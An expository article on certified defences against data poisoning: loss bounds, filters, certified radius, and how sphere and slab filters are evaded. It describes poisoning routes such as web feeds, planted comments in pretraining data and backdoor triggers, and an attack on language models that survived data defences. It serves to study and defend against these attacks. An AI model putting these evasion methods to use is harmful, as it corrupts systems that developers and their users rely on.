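# Certified defences against data poisoning: loss bounds, the need for clean data, differential privacy, smoothing and voting ensembles

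## What does a certified defence against data poisoning promise?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker who can add, alter or remove training examples can change how the model behaves without modifying it directly. A certified defence is a training method with a mathematical proof that, if the attacker corrupts no more than a stated number of examples, and only in stated ways, a specified effect on the model cannot exceed a specified size. Defences differ considerably in the kinds of corruption they cover and the effects they limit, so two certificates with the same number may offer very different protection.

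In the usual setting the training data consist of n examples, each an input paired with a label: a photograph and the name of the object in it, say, or an email and the mark "spam" or "legitimate". A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a predicted label f(x). Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them until the predictions fit the examples. To measure the fit, developers choose a loss ℓ(f(x), y), a number that grows as the prediction gets worse for the true label y, and then look for parameters that make the average loss over the training data,

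(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

as small as possible. What they care about in the end is test error, the share of wrong predictions on fresh examples that played no part in training. The procedure lowers the average over whatever examples arrive, genuine or not, and that gives an attacker an opening.

### Kinds of attack

An availability attack, which some authors call untargeted or indiscriminate, lowers the model's overall accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes an early example against SpamBayes, an email filter. The attacker sends junk mail full of words common in legitimate mail. Once those messages enter the training data labelled "spam", the filter gives legitimate mail a high spam score.

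A targeted attack aims to change a model's predictions on particular inputs without affecting the rest. One example in the same survey makes a speech recogniser misidentify a particular digit when a particular person says it. Such an attack has little effect on average test error. If the attacker causes one extra error in a test set of 10,000 inputs, test error rises by 0.01 percentage points.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to react to a trigger, and later puts the trigger into an input. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings when a traffic cone is in view. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

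### How outsiders reach the training data

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish two ways an outsider can poison training data. The outsider can post corrupted material on the web and wait for someone's software to collect it, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter.

Poison Fountain is a current example of the waiting route. The project launched in January 2026, and its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026). It offers website owners links to an endless supply of faulty material. Owners can hide these links in their pages for crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) to pick up.

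Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that Common Crawl, a public web archive from which developers build many training sets, stored 14 documents from the project's feed between January and June 2026. The researchers also audited a sample of the output by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the code, such as a function with its two branches swapped. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of raw files from GitHub. That pipeline works on public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the code to one.

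The researchers found only fourteen documents, all from the developer's own server. The one independent deployment on their list had left no record in the archive. They did not train a model on the output, so its effect remains unknown. They did show that outsiders' material gets into the archive. One page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated text, also appeared in FineWeb, a released training set for language models.

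An outsider can poison training data without owning a website, by commenting on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would end up in training data. They found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page tried. At that rate, an attacker would have to try somewhat under 200,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, which is feasible with automated commenting.

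### Threat models and how to count poisons

Commenters and website owners mostly insert new examples, but people with more access can do other things. A paid annotator can flip labels, someone who controls a source can withdraw examples from it, and someone who controls stored files can alter the inputs. A threat model specifies which of these actions the attacker may take, how many examples those actions may affect, and what the attacker knows. The maximum number of affected examples, r, is the poisoning budget, which some papers state instead as a fraction α of the training data.

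Sosnin and colleagues call an attack bounded if each change to an example must stay small by some measure, such as a limit on how much any pixel may change, and unbounded if the attacker may put in anything. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data, the model's design, its starting parameters and the training settings. Graf and colleagues' commenter knows none of these, but a certificate against the well-informed attacker also covers the commenter, as long as the commenter stays within the same budget and makes the same kinds of change.

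Backdoor attacks need a wider threat model because the attacker also changes the input at test time. A certificate for a clean photograph of a road does not automatically cover the same photograph with a cone added. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore treats changes to the training data alone and joint changes to the training data and test input as separate settings.

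Two papers that allow an attacker the same actions may still count them differently. Suppose the attacker replaces image C in the training set {A, B, C, D} with a doctored version, C′, so that the poisoned set is {A, B, C′, D}. The symmetric difference is the number of examples that appear in only one of the two sets. Those are C and C′, so the swap counts as 2. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two lists of equal length differ. Only the third position differs, so the same swap counts as 1.

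*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a defence in which many models vote, measures an attack by the symmetric difference. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it certifies at least half the test images against up to nine insertions or deletions in the training set. Replacing an image takes one deletion and one insertion, so the same guarantee covers only four replacements. However, a proof against ten replacements gives no automatic protection against even one insertion, because replacements leave the size of the training set unchanged.

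Under the symmetric difference, an image with a new label is a new example, so one flipped label also counts as 2. But Levine and Feizi count each flip as 1 in their second defence, which covers attackers who can only flip labels. Its comparable figure on CIFAR-10 is 392 flips. Most of the difference between nine and 392 comes from the narrower threat model, because if the attacker cannot change the images, the defender can safely learn from all of them and only has to guard against flipped labels.

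### Why tests against known attacks prove little

Most defences against poisoning are empirical, which means that their designers observed how certain attacks work, built a countermeasure and measured how well it did. Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, describes the main families, including sanitisation, which removes training examples that look like outliers. One version looks for the detectable trace that backdoor poisons tend to leave in the statistics of the model's internal representation of the data. This can work well against the attacks that inspired it, but an attacker who knows about the filter can look for poisons that leave no such trace. Hammoudeh notes that adapting an attack in this way often takes very little effort. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also describes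 traditional defences as often specific to one attack or one model.

The difficulty is partly the number of possible attacks. An attacker who can insert a single greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can choose from 256⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. A defence that survives ten published attacks, or ten thousand, has been tested against a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and a competent attacker will search among the rest.

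Routine data cleaning is an even weaker safeguard. Zhang and colleagues took documents poisoned by three published attacks, along with clean versions of the same documents, and ran them through common filters and cleaning pipelines. The survival rates of poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests a larger share of the poisoned documents survived.

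A certificate avoids the search through attacks because its proof covers every training set within the budget, including those that nobody has thought of. It guarantees nothing outside the threat model. If the proof allows for nine insertions and the attacker makes ten, the defence may still hold, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

### Distributional and pointwise guarantees

A certified defence can limit a model's average loss under poisoning or the effect of poisoning on a single prediction. Levine and Feizi draw this distinction when they compare their own certificate, which covers single predictions, with the bound on a model's loss that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang proved in 2017. Both works use the word "certified" for these different guarantees.

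The 2017 result is a distributional guarantee, a bound on average loss or error over test data. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails and assumes that attackers wrote at most 300 of them, so that α is 3%. The guarantee might be that test error will stay below 12% whatever those 300 emails contain. The company should expect fewer than 120 mistakes in 1,000 new messages. But the bound does not determine which messages are misclassified, so the mistakes could all fall on mail from one customer, and an attacker with a single target could succeed completely without violating the bound.

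Such guarantees also typically assume that the clean training data and the test data are drawn from the same distribution, and the bound then holds with high probability. If the filter is later used in a country whose mail looks quite different, the 12% no longer applies. Results of this type are older than the current interest in poisoning; Levine and Feizi trace them to work from 1995 on learning from data with flipped labels.

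Levine and Feizi's guarantee is pointwise, meaning it covers one input at a time. Suppose the filter marks an email from a bank as legitimate, and the certificate for that email is 8. Then no attacker who inserts or deletes up to eight training emails can change that classification. The proof assumes nothing about where the email came from. The bank's next email needs its own certificate, which might be 20 or 0.

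A pointwise certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the email is a forgery, the certificate shows only that eight poisoned examples cannot change the filter's wrong answer. A model that labelled every message "legitimate" would be perfectly stable but useless, so researchers report pointwise results together with accuracy.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

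The certified radius of an input is the number of poisons up to which its pointwise certificate holds; for the bank's email it is 8. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least r. When researchers plot it against r they get a curve that can only fall, since an input certified against ten poisons is also certified against nine. Here is an invented one for a test set of 1,000 images:

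| Poisons, r | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 86% | 77% | 64% | 50% | 28% | 0% |

At r = 0 there is no attack, so the first figure is plain accuracy on the test set, with 860 images classified correctly. At r = 10 the figure is 64%, which means the model classifies 640 images correctly and would still do so under any ten poisons. The other 220 correctly classified images have a radius below ten.

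An attacker may not be able to flip those 220. Most certificates are what Sosnin and colleagues call sound but incomplete, which means that whatever they certify is true, but they miss some inputs that are safe. Similarly, the zero at r = 25 means that no correctly classified image is proven safe against 25 poisons, though the model might still classify images well with that many in practice.

The median certified radius, which Levine and Feizi call median certified robustness, summarises the curve as the largest r at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. In the table it is 15. It is useful for comparing models but leaves out much of the curve, including the model's accuracy before any attack. If that accuracy is below 50%, the median doesn't exist. One of Levine and Feizi's models for CIFAR-10 classified only 44.52% of the test images correctly before any attack, and their table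 lists its median as "N/A".

Certified accuracy is also pessimistic because Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole budget against each test input separately. In the table, an image is excluded from the 64% if any set of ten poisons might change its prediction, even if that set would have no effect on the other 999 images. A real attacker must choose one set of ten, and the model trained on it then classifies every image. That model's accuracy on these 1,000 images is at least 64% and may well be much higher.

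## How did the first certified bound on loss work?

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how to calculate an upper bound on the average test loss that any attacker with a given poisoning budget can cause. Their method takes a clean dataset, an outlier filter and the budget, and returns both the bound and a concrete attack, so a developer can see how far the bound is above the loss from an attack that is actually possible. The bound relies on two approximations, so it is a slightly weaker proof than "certified" suggests.

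By then, theorists had studied corrupted training data for about thirty years. In a model that Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary with unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that, for essentially every learning problem, a learner can guarantee an error rate e only if the adversary's share of the examples is at most e/(1 + e), or about 4.8% for a target error of 5%. Many practical methods tolerate much less. Long and Servedio showed in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* that for linear classifiers that minimise a convex substitute for the error rate, as the 2017 defence does, the tolerable share also shrinks in proportion to the margin, the gap between the clean examples and the boundary that separates the classes. In related work, researchers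 designed robust ways to estimate averages and other statistics in many dimensions. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that such results apply to specific algorithms and concern their behaviour in the limit. A developer with 13,000 images and an ordinary outlier filter therefore could not use them to calculate a bound on loss.

### The game between attacker and defender

The analysis treats poisoning as a game. It begins with n clean examples, drawn at random from the same distribution as the test data. The attacker sees these and adds αn poisoned examples. The defender receives the mixture, removes outliers, trains a model on the rest and incurs that model's test loss. The attacker knows the defender's whole procedure but may only add examples, not change or delete the clean ones.

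In this game, n counts only the clean examples, so α is larger than the poisoned share of the final training set. For example, at α = 30%, an attacker adds 300 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, and 23% of the final set is poisoned.

The model is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the model has a matching list of parameters θ. It computes a score ⟨θ, x⟩ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and it predicts the sign of the score. The defender trains it with the hinge loss,

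ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩),

which makes it a support vector machine (SVM). The loss is zero if the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1. The average hinge loss is therefore never smaller than the share of errors, and a ceiling on the first is also a ceiling on the second.

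The hinge loss, however, has no upper limit. An attacker who can submit an input with very large entries can give it a very large loss, and training will then adjust the model to fit that one example. The defender therefore has to filter the data before training.

### The sphere and slab filters

A filter defines a feasible set F, the region of inputs and labels that it lets through. Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters, both based on the centres of the classes. Write μ₊ for the average input with label +1, μ₋ for the average input with label −1, and μ_y for the centre that belongs to label y. The sphere filter keeps an example if it lies within a distance r_y of its own class centre:

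F_sphere = {(x, y) : ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y}.

The slab filter looks only at the line through the two centres. It projects each example onto that line and keeps the example if the projection lies close enough to its own centre:

F_slab = {(x, y) : |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋_y⟩| ≤ s_y},

where μ₋_y is the centre of the opposite class. The defender chooses the thresholds r_y and s_y, for instance so that 30% of the data falls outside.

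The slab is useful because a sphere alone leaves a lot of room for poisoned examples in high dimensions. Suppose that inputs have 784 entries and that a typical clean image differs from its class centre by about 1 in each. Its distance from the centre is then about √784 = 28, so the sphere needs a radius of about 28 to include it. A poisoned example could then lie 28 from the centre in the direction of the other class, even though clean images differ from the centre by only about 1 in that direction. The slab excludes such an example because it limits distance along that direction.

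In the main experiments the filter used the true class centres, which no real defender knows. The authors call it an oracle and used it as a test of the best case, since a dataset that is vulnerable behind an ideal filter gives cause for worry. (A filter that estimates the centres from poisoned data is considerably weaker.)

### From test loss to the minimax loss

The defender wants to know the highest test loss that any set of αn poisons can cause. Calculating it directly is intractable in general, because each candidate set of poisons produces a different trained model. Steinhardt and colleagues replaced this loss, step by step, with a quantity they could calculate.

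The paper first approximates the test loss by the average loss on the clean training data. This approximation fails if the model overfits, meaning that it does well on the training examples but badly on new ones. A theorem in an appendix limits the difference between the two losses. For 13,007 training examples and 99% confidence, the limit is about 0.03 × ρR, where ρ is the greatest length allowed for θ and R is the greatest length of an input. The difference is negligible if ρR is 1, but if ρR is 10 it could be as large as 0.3, several times the losses that the paper later certifies. A defender can reduce ρ, but this makes the model less flexible.

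The next step adds the loss on the poisons that pass the filter:

(1/n) Σ_clean ℓ ≤ (1/n) (Σ_clean ℓ + Σ_poison ℓ).

This one is a true inequality, because the hinge loss is never negative, so adding terms can't reduce the sum. The two sides are close if the trained model fits the poisons well, because their loss is then close to zero. If the model badly misclassifies them, the right-hand side can be much larger than the left.

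The last approximation is that the defender trains on all the clean examples. A real filter discards some clean outliers along with the poisons, but the difference should be small unless the filter is so strict that it removes clean examples that matter to the model.

After these steps the attacker and the defender are fighting over the same quantity, the combined loss on clean and poisoned data. Training minimises it and the attacker tries to make that minimum as high as possible. The result is the minimax loss:

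M = max over poisons in F of [ min over θ of (1/n) (Σ_clean ℓ + Σ_poison ℓ) ].

M is still hard to calculate because the attacker moves first and has to anticipate the training. The paper therefore reverses the order, so that the defender fixes θ first and the attacker chooses the poisons after seeing θ. The attacker does at least as well with this extra information, so the reversed game gives an upper bound on M.

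The reversed game is also much easier to solve. Against a fixed θ, the attacker should find the one feasible example with the highest loss and submit αn copies of it. Their total loss, divided by n, is α times the loss of that example. This gives

U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + α × (highest loss of θ on any example in F),

and M ≤ U(θ) for every θ. The defender can try as many values of θ as time allows and keep the lowest U.

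### A small example

Suppose each input is a single number and there are 100 clean examples. Of the 50 with label +1, 40 lie at x = 2 and ten at x = 0.5, so their centre is 1.7. The 50 with label −1 are the mirror image. The attacker may add five poisons, so α = 0.05. The filter keeps anything within 2.7 of its class centre, so a poison with label +1 can lie as far down as x = −1, among the inputs of the other class. Against any positive θ, x = −1 is the attacker's best choice, and the loss there is 1 + θ.

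| θ | Average clean loss | Highest feasible loss | U(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 |

The lowest value is 0.15, so no five poisons can raise the combined loss above 0.15. The bound on M is tight because the attacker can reach 0.15 with five copies of the example at x = −1. Training on the poisoned data then yields θ = 2 and a total loss of 15, which is 0.15 when divided by n = 100.

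But the attack has done no harm, because at θ = 2 every clean example has a loss of zero. The whole 0.15 comes from the five poisons, which the model gets wrong. The slack comes from adding the loss on the poisons in the analysis, and searching over θ will not remove it.

The bound in this example also depends heavily on the filter. If the defender reduces the allowed distance from 2.7 to 1.2, all the clean examples still pass, but a poison with label +1 can no longer lie below x = 0.5. Its loss at θ = 2 is therefore zero, and the bound drops from 0.15 to 0.

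### The algorithm

Real models have hundreds or thousands of parameters, so the defender needs an efficient way to search for a good θ. Steinhardt and colleagues used online learning, a family of methods in which a learner updates its model round by round while an opponent may choose the losses. Their algorithm runs for αn rounds, one for each poison in the budget. In every round it does four things:

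1. It finds the feasible example with the highest loss under the current θ.
2. It calculates U(θ) and records the value if it is the lowest so far.
3. It adds the example to a growing candidate attack.
4. It adjusts θ slightly to reduce the clean loss plus α times the loss on that example.

With the hinge loss, the first task amounts to minimising y⟨θ, x⟩ over F. For the sphere and slab filters this is a standard quadratic program, which the algorithm solves once for each label.

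At the end, the defender has the lowest recorded bound, U*, and a complete set of αn poisons. Training a model on the clean data plus those poisons gives a combined loss. M is the worst case over all attacks, including this one, so it lies between that loss and U*.

Those numbers approach each other if the online learner has low regret. Regret is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. In each round the learner faces the worst feasible example for its current θ, so its loss in that round is exactly U(θ). The best single model in hindsight is the one that minimises the loss on the clean data and the whole candidate attack, which is the model that the defender would train on the poisoned data. Dividing by the number of rounds gives

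average regret = (average of U over the rounds) − (combined loss under the candidate attack).

U* is the lowest of the recorded values, so it cannot exceed their average. The gap between the upper bound and the attack is therefore at most the average regret. For this algorithm, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn), so running four times as many rounds halves the guaranteed limit on the gap. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the same kind of argument to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem, which states that the order of play makes no difference in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

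The method requires a loss that is convex in θ, meaning roughly that its graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The guarantee of low regret depends on convexity, and so does the definition of M, which assumes that the defender finds the θ with the lowest combined loss. In a neural network, the attacker might place poisons that lead training into a poor valley, and the resulting loss could exceed M. Steinhardt and colleagues say their upper bounds would not be valid in that setting. The feasible set, however, can have any shape, and may even consist of separate points, as long as the defender can find its worst example.

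### Results on images

The method was tested with the idealised filter on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, each with 784 pixels. Dogfish has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. A previously trained neural network had turned each Dogfish image into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the defender trained only a linear classifier on these lists.

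With up to 30% poison, test error on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish stayed at or below 4% under every attack tested. The certified bounds were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. If the approximations hold, the worst possible error on MNIST-1-7 is therefore below 7%, even though the attacker can add 3,902 images.

The bound was much tighter here than in the small example above. Except at low α, the trained model fitted the poisons almost perfectly, so their loss added little to the bound. The algorithm's attack also did more damage than two standard attacks, one that flipped labels and one that gradually adjusted the poisons to raise the test loss. The algorithm put most of its poisons around a single spot on the edge of F, although it could have spread them anywhere in F.

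The 2017 bounds were low largely because of the filter. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, calculated the same type of bound for SVMs without a filter. With only 3% poison, a tenth of the 2017 budget, they got 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, both far higher than the 2017 figures. Yet the strongest attack they tried on MNIST-1-7 reached only 3.6% error, so a high bound does not show that a dataset is easy to poison. They suspect part of the gap comes from using the hinge loss in place of the error rate, since a few badly misclassified examples can raise the average loss much more than the number of errors.

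The same work gives a reason to be careful with the Dogfish certificate. Without a filter, the best attacks with 3% poison, or 54 images, produced an error of 6.5% on the clean training images but 31.8% on the test images. The attacks exploited access to the test images, which is easy against a classifier with more parameters than training examples. The work does not present 31.8% as a fair estimate of error on fresh data. Still, the first approximation in the 2017 derivation equates clean training loss with test loss, and the two differed greatly on unfiltered Dogfish. The bound assumes that the sphere and slab filters prevent such a gap, and they may well do so.

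### Why text was easier to attack

Steinhardt and colleagues ran the same method on two text datasets. Enron contains 4,137 emails, marked as spam or legitimate, with 5,166 distinct words. The IMDB dataset contains 25,000 reviews, marked as positive or negative, with 89,527 distinct words. Each input recorded which words a document contained, but not their order. Without poison, the classifiers were right 97% of the time on Enron and 88% on IMDB.

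Text adds a constraint, because word counts must be whole numbers. The upper bound calculation dropped this constraint and allowed fractional counts. The bound remained valid, but it now covered many attacks that nobody could carry out. The candidate attack did need whole numbers. A solver could find approximately optimal ones for Enron, but IMDB was too large for that, so the fractions were rounded at random. As a result, the gap between the bound and the attack was wide on both datasets.

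On IMDB, the attack got past the filter even though the filter used the true class centres. Adding 3% poison (750 reviews) raised test error from 12% to 23%. That is roughly 2,750 extra mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews, or between three and four for every poisoned review.

The paper attributes this to the large number of irrelevant words. A classifier of reviews gets most of its information from a limited vocabulary, but the filter has to allow for normal variation in all 89,527 words. Each irrelevant word enlarges the feasible set without moving the centres of the two classes further apart. An attacker can then construct a review that passes both outlier tests but pulls the model strongly in the wrong direction.

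Suya and colleagues later quantified this explanation. They measured each dataset along the direction in which the clean model separates the classes, and compared the distance between the class centres with the spread of examples within a class and with the width of the feasible set. The table gives their results for SVMs without a filter. They did not run their attacks on IMDB because it would have taken too long.

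| Dataset | Distance between classes ÷ spread | Distance between classes ÷ width of feasible set | Rise in error with 3% poison (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Dogfish | 5.14 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| IMDB | 2.57 | 0.002 | not measured |
| Enron | 1.18 | 0.01 | 31.9 |

The two ratios correspond to the two terms of U. Classes that are far apart relative to their spread allow a low clean loss. A narrow feasible set limits the loss of the worst poison. In IMDB, the distance between the classes is only 0.2% of the feasible set's width, so a poisoned review can lie hundreds of times further out than the distance between a typical positive review and a typical negative one.

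Suya and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across a few datasets does not prove that these ratios cause the vulnerability. One of their experiments comes closer to proving it, because it changed only the feasible set. They kept the clean MNIST-1-7 images as they were and let the poisons use pixel values up to 10 instead of 1. The poisons then raised the error by 15.6 percentage points instead of 2.4.

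In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) reached 29% on IMDB with 750 reviews, compared with 23% for the earlier attack. The comparison is not exact, since they attacked filters that removed only 5% of each class and that the poisons could influence. But they also identified a weakness in the earlier attack. It maximises the combined loss, and when α is small the model may do best to ignore the poisons and fit the clean data, as in the example with five poisons. Their improved version first chooses a model with high test error, then looks for poisons that this model would fit well, which makes training more likely to end up near it. Against a filter that discards examples with a high loss, the older attack raised Enron's test error to 10%, and the improved one raised it to about 24%.

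## Why did the first bound need clean data?

The 2017 method uses clean data to calculate its bound, position its filter and justify its approximations. A researcher testing a defence on a public dataset has clean data, but a company that needs protection because it has just collected a million messages from strangers does not.

### The formula and its assumptions

The bound U(θ) adds the model's average loss on the clean examples to α times the highest loss of any example that the filter lets through. To calculate the first term, the defender has to know which examples are clean, but a defender who knew that could delete the poisoned ones and would not need a certificate.

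Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge this. They offer the bounds as a way to assess defences at the design stage, and say the bounds do not guarantee the performance of a deployed model. For instance, a developer could run the method on several known image datasets and trust the defence more on new images if the bounds are low on all of them. The bounds differed widely between datasets, so how far that trust is justified depends on how similar the new images are to those already tested.

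A defender without clean data can use the loss on the mixed data for the first term, as long as the filter has removed few clean examples. The hinge loss is never negative, so the total loss on the mixed set is at least as high as the loss on its clean part, and the resulting bound is too high but still safe. In the earlier example with 100 clean examples and five poisons at x = −1, this gives 0.30 instead of 0.15, because the poisons count once as data and once as the worst case. The substitution doesn't fix the second term, which is correct only if the poisons had no influence on what the filter lets through.

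The bound relies on two approximations that are also claims about clean data: clean training loss is close to test loss, and the filter discards no important clean examples. A defender with a mixed set cannot check either claim directly. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit the second by placing poisons so that the filter discards particularly useful clean examples, though they did not try this.

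### How poisons move the filter

Some filters do not depend on the training data, such as one that accepts only documents made up of approved words. The sphere and slab filters need the centre of each class, and the main 2017 experiments used the true centres. A real defender has to estimate the centres from the mixed data, so the poisons affect where the filter goes.

Suppose there are 60 clean examples with label +1, centred on (3, 0), and 40 with label −1, centred on (−3, 0). The sphere filter allows a distance of 9 from the class centre, and the slab filter allows a distance of 2 along the line between the two centres. The attacker wants to place poisoned examples with label +1 at (−6, 9), well beyond the centre of the other class.

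| Data used to estimate the centres | Centre of class +1 | Poison's distance from it (limit 9) | Distance along the line (limit 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | (3, 0) | 12.7 | 9 | removed |
| Clean data and 3 poisons | (2.6, 0.4) | 12.1 | 7.9 | removed |
| Clean data and 30 poisons | (0, 3) | 8.5 | 0 | kept |

Each poison gets through only because the other 29 are there. Together the 30 poisons make up a third of their class, so they pull its centre a third of the way towards themselves, which brings them inside the sphere. The shift also turns the slab, because the line between the two class centres, which was horizontal, now rises at 45 degrees. The direction from the new centre to the poisons is at a right angle to this line, so their distance along it is zero and the slab filter treats them as perfectly typical.

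The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for MNIST-1-7 has the same geometry. It puts nearly all its poisoned points in one place, far on the other side of the opposite class. These points move the estimated centre and rotate the slab until that place falls inside the filter.

### Bounding an attack on the filter

The worst case is much harder to calculate when poisoned examples can move the filter. If the filter is fixed, the attacker's best response to a given θ is to submit copies of a single example. But the attacker has to choose the whole set together when the filter can move, because some poisoned examples may be useful only for shifting a centre so that others pass the filter.

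Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to do this for SVMs with two classes. They describe the attack by the positions of the poisons and the share of the budget at each position, and they allow fractional shares. They show that four positions are enough, two for each class. In each class, one position holds poisons with a positive hinge loss, which do the damage, and the other holds poisons with zero loss, which can help only by moving the class centre. Four are enough because the attacker can merge any two positions of the same kind in the same class at their weighted average. This changes neither the class centres nor the total loss, and the merged poisons still pass the filter.

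That leaves seven vectors: the four positions, the two clean class centres and θ. The filter's limits and the attacker's total loss depend only on the inner products between these vectors, such as ⟨θ, x⟩. It is therefore enough to find a 7 × 7 table of inner products instead of four images with 784 pixels each. Finding the best table is a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently, and the table can then be converted back into positions.

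The programme works only for fixed shares of the budget. The algorithm therefore draws many combinations of shares at random, solves the programme for each and keeps the worst result. Random draws may miss the worst combination, so the computed upper bound could be slightly too low. The attack is also no longer guaranteed to come close to the bound, because a mixture of two attacks that each pass the filter may not pass it.

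With 30% poison, the attack raised test error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. With the true centres, the certified bound for the same budget had been 7%. On Dogfish, error rose from 1% to 22%. The damage was limited to large budgets. At 5% poison or less, the highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, and the paper describes both datasets as still resilient. A small budget achieves little because it hardly moves the centre, as in the example above with three poisons among 60 clean examples.

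### Attacks that leave the filter where it is

An attacker with a small budget can still do a lot of harm if the filter leaves enough room. Koh and colleagues tested this with 3% poison against five sanitisation filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class:

- the distance filter, which is the sphere filter with estimated centres
- the slab filter, also with estimated centres
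- a loss filter, which trains a model on all the data and discards the examples that it fits worst
- a nearest-neighbour filter, which discards examples that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour
- a subspace filter, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and discards examples that stick out in other directions.

They ran each filter separately and judged each attack by the error it caused against the most effective filter. Even so, the attacks raised error from 3% to 24% on Enron, from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish. Error on MNIST-1-7 barely changed.

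The attacks put many poisons in nearly the same place. A tight cluster defeats the nearest-neighbour filter, since the poisons are one another's neighbours. It often defeats the loss filter too, because fitting a cluster reduces a model's training loss more than fitting a single odd example. Concentrating the poisons doesn't make the attack less effective. Koh and colleagues proved that, for an SVM behind a fixed filter of a suitable shape, two distinct poisons, one per class, can reproduce the effect of any larger variety. The attacks search for the most harmful positions that the distance and slab filters allow. The fastest version took 27 seconds to find an attack that raised the error on Enron to 17%.

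Most of these attacks worked even though they were calculated as if the filter had been fitted to clean data, so they depended little on moving the class centres. Accounting for the filter's movement added only a few percentage points to the effect of one attack on Enron. Knowing the true centres would therefore have helped a defender little on Enron or IMDB, where the feasible set was already too large. The movement mattered more on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, where the same attack raised error by 1.1 points when calculated without it and by 7.5 points when calculated to exploit it. Both figures are far below the 39 points achieved with the semidefinite programme, so a defender who tested only with this attack would have badly underestimated the danger.

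In the experiments, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. When the defender trained differently or used a different loss, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably. The attacks still got past the other four filters.

Filters do help. In an experiment by Suya and colleagues, the best attack on the Enron spam dataset raised error to 34.8% without a filter and to 28.8% with the sphere and slab filters. Even with the filters, the spam classifier got more than a quarter of emails wrong, which few users would accept.

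Cleaning the training data has also had limited success against more recent attacks on other kinds of model. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), removing the most suspicious 5% of each class gave malware detectors only limited protection, because the poisoned files were valid programs that closely resembled normal ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

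Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would be enough. For many natural distributions, including the bell curve in many dimensions, an attacker can shift the average substantially with examples that each look normal. The defender could instead fit the filter to a small set of trusted examples that the attacker cannot reach. Such a set may be expensive to collect, and it was an open question whether a small one would suffice. With a large trusted set, the defender could train on it alone.

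### Robust estimators as a reply

A stronger reply is that the 2017 filters failed because they used plain averages, and that statisticians have better ways to estimate a centre from corrupted data. Plain averages do worse as the number of dimensions, d, grows. As in the earlier example with 784 entries, a sphere filter needs a radius of about √d to admit clean examples that vary by about 1 in each entry. If the poisons all sit at that distance in the same direction, a poisoned share α shifts the average by about α√d. For α = 3%, the shift is about 0.84 with 784 entries and about 9 with 89,527, the number of words in IMDB.

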